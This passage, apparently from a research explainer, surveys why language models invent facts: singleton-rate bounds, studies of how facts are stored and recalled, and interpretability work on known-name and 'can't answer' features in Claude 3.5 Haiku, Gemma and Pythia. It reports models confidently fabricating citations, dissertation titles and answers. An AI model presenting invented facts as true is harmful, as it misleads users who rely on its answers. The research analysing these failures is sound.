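| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The model in the proof memorises every answer in its training text, including singletons, which appear only once. It invents dates only for people whose birthdays are not in the text, so the theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the text. Real networks also fail to recall many facts that were in their training text, so their error rates can be well above the theorem's minimum.

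Putting more "I don't know" answers in the training text would help only somewhat. If the text leaves questions about obscure birthdays unanswered 30 per cent of the time, the model in the proof abstains at the same rate on people it has never seen and picks a date at random the other 70 per cent of the time.

The 20 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training text. The theorem assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training text. The error rate would be higher if users asked mostly about obscure people and lower if they asked mostly about Einstein.

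### Capitals and citations

Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and so is the lower bound on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get capitals wrong, but a lower bound of zero can't guarantee that. An ordinary person's dates of birth and death, by contrast, may appear in a single obituary. Minutes of town meetings are another likely source of singletons.

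Invented citations are harder to explain, because a published paper usually appears on its author's web page and CV, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for citations should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known failures of language models. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with made-up cases. For OpenAI's preprint, researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. ChatGPT dated it to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

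These failures don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum rate of invention. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the failures come from how networks store such facts. A database of titles from the same training text would return them more reliably than a neural network does. Kalai and Vempala add that a network may have far more parameters than there are articles and still lack room for every title, because the same parameters must also store everything else. If this is right, letting a model consult a database should reduce invented citations, even when the database contains only information from the training text.

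The first theorem, which does not assume that facts are arbitrary, covers this kind of failure too. If no setting of a model's parameters would let it pass the is-it-valid test, it must make errors however often the facts appear. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't use the earlier words that show whether the sentence is about a woman or a man. If both sentences are equally common, it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, whatever its training text.

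Letter counting is a modern example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. OpenAI's preprint assumes that the two models had similar training data. On that assumption, missing facts can't explain V3's mistake, and the preprint concludes that V3 was a poorer model for the task.

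### The earlier theorem and its assumptions

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem concerns a model that writes statements without a prompt. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text is entirely true, and that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. A typical fact in their setting is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular place last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appeared exactly once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

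Under the earlier theorem, the rate of invention is, with 99 per cent probability, at least the singleton rate minus three terms: miscalibration, 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and 7/√N. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio term alone would be 300/364, or 0.82. This makes the theorem of little use for birthdays. It works best when the false alternatives are almost unlimited, as with lunches. The later theorem subtracts only 2/364 in place of the 300/364, and it also covers prompts and abstentions.

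Kalai and Vempala also assume that, after training, every statement missing from the text is equally likely to be true. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for people with predictable habits. A model could learn that someone orders the same sandwich every day, and would then invent fewer facts about that person's lunches.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) takes this objection further. Chemistry has regularities that make some untested compounds much more plausible than others. If all unseen statements were instead equally likely to be true, and falsehoods vastly outnumbered facts, a model would have almost no chance of saying anything both new and correct.

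They therefore separate a "frontier" of plausible new statements from the many arbitrary ones. If half of the frontier statements a model produces are likely to be true, it should invent one fact for every one it discovers. If only a tenth are, it should invent nine for every one it discovers.

A similar objection applies to the later theorem, which treats answers as random and unrelated. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2001 was probably born in the 1970s, so a model could guess the year of birth fairly well without having seen it. The exact day is much closer to random, as the theorem assumes.

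### Whether invention is inevitable

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never invents anything. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text gives a date in 80 per cent of its answers about birthdays, a model that always abstains has a δ of 0.8, enough to cancel the rest of the bound. It also gives every date a probability of zero, so its loss on the training text is infinite.

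A model that only recited true passages from its training text would also avoid errors, but it would give no probability to new sentences. OpenAI's preprint describes a more useful exception, a program that answers questions using a fixed table and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". This is slightly too strong, because the minimum error rate depends on the model's calibration and on the kind of fact. OpenAI's post on the paper argues that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining when uncertain, though the common practice of giving no credit for abstentions discourages this.

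In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a stronger conclusion by a different method, Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They take a numbered list of language models, which may be endless as long as a program could generate it, and a numbered list of all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

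The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to each question n differs from the replies of models 1 to n. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions, whatever its architecture, training method or prompt. Model 7, for example, is wrong about question 7 and every later question.

The argument is valid, but it has little bearing on birthdays, because it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. It doesn't show that any question people ask has such a correct answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that it assumes a ground truth defined outside the set of models. Xu and colleagues also count every reply other than the one correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". They therefore prove that no language model can answer every possible question correctly, but not that a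 model has to make something up.

A model can also be wrong infinitely often and still be wrong very rarely. If it failed on every question longer than a million words, it would fail on infinitely many questions, but people almost never ask questions that long. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens Xu and colleagues' theorem by constructing a single set of acceptable answers on which every model fails infinitely often, but it also argues that these errors can be made negligibly rare.

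Kalai and Vempala's approach is much more useful than Xu and colleagues' theorem for explaining the chatbots' wrong birthdays, because it gives an error rate and connects it to something measurable in the training text. The theorem applies to more systems, including post-trained ones, but it gives no reason to expect more errors about an electrician's birthday than about Einstein's.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

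Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by changing how often facts appeared in training. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training text was 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This share could stay below the singleton rate without violating the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

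Missing facts may not account for the whole increase. Of the 10,000 records, at most 5,000 can be distinct at a singleton rate of 0 per cent, while all of them are distinct at 100 per cent. A model trained on more films can mix them up in more ways, such as by giving one film another's director.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies, varying the singleton rate from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Again, the models invented less when fewer facts appeared only once.

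They also tested whether a less calibrated model invents less, which the theorem allows but doesn't guarantee. Near the end of training, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times each, which made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those examples. Its rate of invention fell by roughly 40 per cent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Under ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly but the rate of invention stayed higher.

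The method was less reliable in the GPT-2 models. Repeating examples late in training made them invent facts more often, while repeating them early reduced invention by 8 to 10 per cent. Since ChatGPT and similar systems are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, the 40 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to the method's effect on them.

Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming their theory. (Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two named reviewers.) Miao and Kearns draw conclusions only about the direction of the effect, because its size varied considerably between kinds of model.

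Uzunoglu and colleagues tested much larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained the models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, both models found more of the correct new formulas. gpt-oss-20b also proposed more wrong new formulas in a further test, which used materials from the same database as the training examples. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the test counted only the recorded formula as correct, even if another would have had the right properties.

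Calibration mattered here too. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration got worse at high singleton rates, and extra singletons no longer led to more correct new formulas.

They also checked whether singletons were merely a sign of more varied training data, a problem that also affects the film experiment. They kept 5,000 element combinations in every set of 10,000 examples and changed only how many appeared once. Correct new formulas still became more common as the singleton rate rose. But they report this control only for correct answers, so variety could still explain part of the rise in wrong answers.

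## How facts are stored, and why some stored facts cannot be recalled

Unlike the model in the singleton-rate proof, real networks often fail to recall facts from their training text, either because the parameters never stored the fact or because the question doesn't trigger recall of a stored fact. The largest recent models seem to have stored nearly all the facts on Wikipedia and to fail mostly at retrieving them.

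### From a name to a fact

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's numbers separately.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", having learned during training that Zhu, an invented person, studied statistics. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise earlier research on how a transformer does this:

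1. Early attention combines the three names at the last one, "Zhu". Many people are called James, and only the full combination identifies this person.
2. The feed-forward parts of the following layers work like a lookup table, with the combined name as the key. They add what the parameters hold about Zhu, such as a birthplace, an employer and a degree, to the numbers at "Zhu". Information only flows forward through the text, so this happens before the words "holds a degree in" can have any effect.
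3. At the end of the sentence, late attention uses those words to pick out the degree from everything stored at "Zhu", and the model gives *Statistics* a high probability.

This simplified picture suggests why a stored fact can be hard to recall. If a question doesn't contain the name that serves as the key, the second step has nothing to look up.

### How a network learns facts about people

Zucchet and colleagues studied how this pathway develops by training a small transformer, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of about 64,000 invented people. Each person had six randomly chosen attributes, so the model couldn't work out one attribute from the others. They then tested it on sentence patterns it had never seen used for that person, so memorising whole sentences didn't help.

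The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers were possible. For example, there were 100 degree subjects, and a model with no information about individuals does best by giving each one a probability of 1 per cent, for a loss of about 6.6 bits. In the second phase, the loss stayed at the level of such a model for a long time. The model learned which attributes belonged to whom only in the third phase.

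The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One likely reason is that it takes several texts about the same person to show that the person's attributes are fixed. But the network was also changing during the plateau, even though its predictions weren't improving. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network from scratch, forcing it to use attention patterns copied from an earlier run. When the patterns came from after the earlier run's plateau, the new network had no plateau. The retrieval pathway apparently has to form before the network can store facts efficiently.

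Mentioning a few people frequently can speed this up, because a network can build the pathway on them and then use it for everyone else. In one run with about 128,000 people, a model trained first on a smaller group and then on the whole population got 94.9 per cent of the attributes right.

The model began giving overconfident answers about people who were not in its training text at almost the same time as it acquired knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on about 16,000 such people. Soon after the plateau ended, its loss on them rose above that of a model with no information about individuals. For example, suppose a model picks one of 100 degree subjects at random, gives it a probability of 80 per cent, and splits the rest evenly among the other 99. Its average loss is 8.9 bits, which is worse than the 6.6 bits it would get by treating all subjects equally.

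One plausible explanation is that the model could learn the attributes of everyone named in the training text, so training never penalised confident answers about people who weren't in it. The model was still less confident about those people than about the people it had seen.

When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model only on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same collapse, so the new facts had probably overwritten entries in the feed-forward lookup table. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

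Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed a milder version of this forgetting in a real language model. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo-7B and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, up to ten times at intervals of 100 steps. Each passage made the correct words more probable, but the gain then faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies of a passage produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster.

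Chang and colleagues hypothesise from these curves that some facts are too rare to learn. If the model loses the gain from one mention before it sees the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. They estimated how far apart mentions must be for this to happen by extending the fitted curves, and they acknowledge that this gap probably differs between kinds of facts.

### Recall rises with model size and topic frequency

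By 2023, researchers had evidence that models struggle with rare facts. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy on questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject. Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined this effect with that of model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and obtained 8,913 references. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex index, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online records, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two results to get a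 quality score between 0 and 1.

The lead author co-founded the company that makes the checking software, so the other authors tested it against human judgements, and it agreed with 94.4 per cent of them. All the disagreements were over real papers that the software had failed to confirm, so it passed no fabricated papers in this test.

For 16 models from four families, Smith and colleagues fitted the equation

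quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from 0 to 1. The equation gives these predictions:

| Model size | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.58 |
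| 405 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Making a model ten times larger has the same effect in this equation as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. Even so, learning about obscure topics by scaling up requires a very large model. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, still about twenty times the size of the largest model they tested.

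The equation explains 60 per cent of the variation in scores across the 16 models and 24 topics, and model size alone explains 42 per cent. The models were all "dense", meaning they use every parameter for every token, and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Much of the rest of the variation must come from differences in training, since the scores of models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23.

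Smith and colleagues interpret the curve as a ratio of signal to noise. A network represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers. It has to represent more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. When the network retrieves one concept, it also picks up interference from others, and it recalls the concept when the signal is stronger than this noise. More frequent mentions of a concept strengthen its signal, while adding dimensions reduces the noise. The typical overlap between two random patterns in N dimensions is about 1/√N, so quadrupling the dimensions halves the noise.

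This interpretation assumes that the signal grows as a power of how often a fact appears, the usable dimensions as a power of the number of parameters, and the frequency of individual facts as a power of the number of works on the topic. The data can't test these assumptions separately. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid for convenience rather than deriving it from the theory. Other explanations in which model size and repetition both help could produce much the same curve.

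The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because a topic with a million works offers far more correct references to choose from than a topic with 32. But the citation counts of correctly recalled papers suggest that frequency matters. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models seem to recall more of the less famous papers.

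The kind of error also changes along the curve. At the bottom, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. In the middle, models often name a real paper but get some details wrong. The share of references that passed every check rose from 30 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 63 per cent at 70 billion and 72 per cent at 405 billion.

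The gains level off among the top models. The largest closed models scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.847. But even DeepSeek's model scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

### Testing for stored facts

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They tested each fact in several ways.

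One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded it, the researchers give the model the article's text up to Paterson's name and ask it to continue. In a second task, they add a direct question to the end of the same passage. The model attempts each task eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of its gradable answers on either task are right. The model isn't allowed to reason first, since it might then work out the answer from other facts.

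The recall test consists of four short questions, asked with the passage removed. Two ask for the bassist, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. To pass, the model must answer each question correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98 per cent of the facts. Yet the strongest models failed to recall 25–33 per cent of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12 per cent even with it. Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least-viewed.

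Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rule. A model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tasks, but it must answer all four recall questions correctly. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of success on each task and question, it would pass at least one encoding task 99 per cent of the time but all four recall questions only 66 per cent of the time. The Wikipedia passage may also contain clues that help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers.

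These problems probably don't account for the whole gap. Even on questions that followed the order of the article, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded. Rephrasing the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so awkward wording alone doesn't explain the failures.

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20 per cent of those that were not encoded. None of the questions required several steps of deduction. Reasoning also made the answers more consistent, which is evidence against the idea that it helps only by producing more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model retrieve what is already stored, perhaps as people recover a forgotten name by thinking about related things.

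### Reversed questions

Researchers call it the "reversal curse" when a model can answer a question in one direction but not the other, as with Oasis and the Boardwalk club. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent when asked direct questions and 74 per cent when asked reversed ones. Reasoning narrowed the difference from 9 percentage points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple-choice form. Reversed questions were then no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had learned the connection in both directions but couldn't always retrieve it in reverse.

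The recall pathway offers another explanation. If a network stores the bassist under the band's name, a question that mentions only Paterson doesn't include the name the model needs to look up the fact. A multiple-choice question does, because Love and Money is one of the options. The model can look up the bassist of each band listed and choose the band whose bassist is Paterson. We would therefore expect the model to succeed on multiple-choice questions even if it had stored the fact in only one direction. Under either explanation, the fact is in the parameters, and the form of the question determines whether the model can recall it.

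### Recognising an answer without producing it

Models can often confirm a fact that they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts*, which traces how it develops. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, one of which was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained only statements, with ten paraphrases of each fact. The researchers then asked the models either to name the cure or to judge whether a proposed cure was correct.

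All the models learned to verify facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was still near zero. When training continued on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed, but verification accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, so the models were not directly trained to reject it.

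The gap also appears in large commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50 per cent of the time. When given a proposed score, it accepted the correct one 80 per cent of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model, asked about each claim separately, would therefore accept only the correct score in about 70 per cent of cases and only the incorrect one in about 2 per cent. In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

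A weak trace of a fact may be enough for a model to recognise it but not to recall it, because verification is an easier task. These percentages therefore don't imply that models keep separate memories for recognising and producing facts. Suppose a model gives the right score a 10 per cent probability and each of 90 wrong scores 1 per cent. Sampling will produce a wrong score nine times out of ten, even though the right one is ten times more probable than any single alternative.

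More reasoning did not noticeably improve generation in Davidson and colleagues' tests. This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' results, but the two groups made different comparisons. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues' basketball figures already include a low level of reasoning. The two groups also tested different kinds of facts. Thinking about related musicians may help a model recall a bassist's name, but there may be few related facts that would help it recall the score of a particular game.

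### Supplying the first token

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models a similar cue by starting each answer with its correct first token and letting the model continue. They excluded single-token answers, which the cue would have given away.

On English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than were additionally corrected by lengthening the cue. The model was also most uncertain at this token, and its uncertainty there predicted errors almost as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer.

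The obvious objection is that the cue is a hint. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and says its name begins with P, Paris is a good guess even for a person who never learned the fact. Sok and colleagues tested this objection on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They compared the correct token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and was about as probable under the model.

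The models changed their answers at similar rates after either token. But they continued more confidently from the correct token than from the wrong one in 60–67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. If they had stored nothing about the answers, we would expect about 50 per cent. Many of these errors therefore involve partly accessible facts, although the margin over chance is modest and some of the corrections are probably lucky guesses.

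The method can't improve a chatbot directly, because someone has to know the answer to supply its first token. Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters without using the answer, but this didn't help Llama 3.1 8B much. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

Rephrasing a question can also bring out a stored fact. Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong and varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62 per cent of these questions. For another 36 per cent, the models kept giving wrong answers without expressing any doubt.

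The 62 per cent figure overstates how easily the models can recall stored facts, because a single success was enough to count. Among the questions that the models sometimes got right, the median success rate across 30 rephrasings was only 17 per cent for Gemma and 13 per cent for Llama. The 36 per cent figure is an upper limit on the share of inaccessible facts, since further rephrasing might recover some of them.

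### Limited capacity and near-complete encoding

Limited capacity can cause errors even though the best models encode 95–98 per cent of the facts in a test. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 27 billion parameters has about 54 billion bits for everything it learns.

Capacity does appear to matter for small models on Calderon and colleagues' own test. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion. As encoding improved, failures of recall made up a growing share of the errors. The strongest models could encode nearly all the facts simply because they are large enough for this particular set.

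The facts in WikiProfile are also relatively prominent. Even those from the least-viewed pages appear in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text. Smith and colleagues' topics include specialised research areas with only a few dozen papers, and the birthdays in the singleton-rate theorem may appear in one obituary or nowhere.

The two studies also measure different things. Calderon and colleagues test encoding by giving the model a passage of about 100 words that leads up to the answer. Smith and colleagues give the model only a topic and ask it to list references, so a low score could mean either that the model hasn't stored the papers or that it has stored them but can't recall them from the topic alone. Supplying the beginning of a real paper's title would help distinguish these cases, but Smith and colleagues used the same short request throughout.

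A model can therefore have encoded nearly everything in a sample of Wikipedia and still lack most of what is in local newspapers, town records and specialist journals. Reasoning or a better question may help it recall the name of Love and Money's bassist, but not an electrician's birthday that was never in the training text.

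## What happens inside a model when it lacks the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial assistant from Anthropic, continues the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. The researchers ran Haiku as if it were a base model by leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. In training text, a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport, so pickleball is a reasonable prediction even if the model has no information about anyone called Michael Batkin.

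When the researchers asked the same question in the usual chat format, Haiku produced an apology for not finding a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Both replies came from the same parameters, so the chat format must activate something in the network that plain text does not.

### Unfamiliar names in base models

A base model's internal activity reflects whether a name is unfamiliar. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check how often a name appeared in it. They compared the names of real subjects, such as the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, with made-up names from a similar background. The median real name in their samples appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median made-up name appeared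 at most twice. A probe that read the network's activity at the end of the name could distinguish the two groups. It generally scored above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, where 0.5 is chance.

The paper's title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but assert only what they know. Someone unsure of Peiper's birthplace could therefore say "Australia" or "his hometown". The Pythia models were instead much more likely to name a particular place, whether or not the person was real, even when the researchers offered them a correct generic ending.

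A second probe could predict, just before the answer began, whether it would be specific or generic. The models therefore carried information about both the name and the kind of answer they would give, but the first had little effect on the second. Pretraining does little to connect the two, because text usually names a place after "was born in", and writers who don't know the place tend to leave the sentence out.

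### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To find out what changes in the chat format, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for part of Haiku's network. It describes the network's activity using 30 million features. A feature is a direction in the activity that ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as a sport or a first name. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

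They found roughly this sequence:

1. Features that respond to the chat format switch on a group of "can't answer" features. This happens for any conversation, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. The words "Michael" and "Batkin" switch on features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that push the model toward naming one. For Batkin, the "can't answer" group outweighs them and the reply begins with an apology.
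4. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate others for familiar names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave one-word answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

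In this account, the assistant declines by default, rather than after searching for a fact and finding nothing. Something familiar enough in the prompt can stop it from declining, and this mechanism can fail.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. They then asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, who is less well known. Haiku declined to name a paper, answering that it had no reliable information about a specific one by Batson.

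For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active, along with two that seemed to represent unknown names, but none of the known-answer features were active. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew as they turned them up.

For Karpathy, several of the features for familiar names and known answers were active, but more weakly than for Jordan. Substantially suppressing them let the "can't answer" features recover, and eventually the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model could not produce a title.

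When a model recognizes a name, it often knows the relevant facts too. Almost any text about Michael Jordan mentions basketball, so a model that has learned his name will nearly always have learned his sport. But Karpathy's name can appear thousands of times in the training data without the model learning the titles of his papers. We should therefore expect models to invent many of the less familiar details about familiar subjects, including details they have stored but cannot recall. A completely made-up name should trigger the default refusal more reliably, and the next section examines this contrast with a larger test.

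Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism, because they generally had to change features by large amounts compared with their normal activity to get interesting effects. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, though the proposed circuit suggests it should have been. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their results for four names in one model show that such a circuit can exist, but not how many of Haiku's invented answers it accounts for.

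### The earlier finding in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2, and they reproduced the main results in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

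One feature responded to the real names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The two features responded in the same way across all four kinds of subject, so they seem to track whether the model recognizes a subject, whatever its kind.

Ferrando and colleagues then used steering, which adds to the network's activity along a chosen direction while it processes a prompt. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, steering with the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature had the opposite effect. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but the steered model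 made up an answer. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's parameters also greatly reduced refusals.

These features came from the base model, yet they changed refusals in the chat model. Post-training apparently used a signal that pretraining had already produced, which fits the Pythia results.

The researchers also linked the features to how models recall facts. In Gemma, the attention in later layers that picks out a stored attribute was weaker for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even for known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

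### Refusals and inventions in three small models

A probe that seems to detect a model's ignorance may only be picking up clues in the question. For example, if a model usually declines questions about recent events, the year in the question may be enough to predict a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions written to separate these two explanations.

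The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff, the date after which little or no training text was available. Another 153 concern obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards (Rod Steiger), and 488 concern later events. A model may get the obscure questions wrong even though the answers were probably in its training text. Without these questions, the ones a model gets wrong would be nearly the same as the ones about recent events.

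Kazei trained a probe on each model's activity just before its reply began, to predict whether the reply would be a refusal or a wrong answer. For comparison, simple classifiers made the same prediction using only the question's words, length, subject area, any year it mentioned and Kazei's difficulty label. Only the probe's margin over the best of these classifiers counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

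| Model | Probe's margin over the question alone | Wrong answers that steering turned into refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 points | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 points | 30–40% at moderate strength, 87% at very high strength |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 points | too few wrong answers for a clear test |

Llama's margin was small enough to be chance, because the model refused 97.5 per cent of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. On two other question sets, the probe predicted Llama's refusals 18 and 25 points better than a prediction from the question alone. All three models therefore seem to have an internal signal of an upcoming refusal, though it is clear on ConfabQA in only two.

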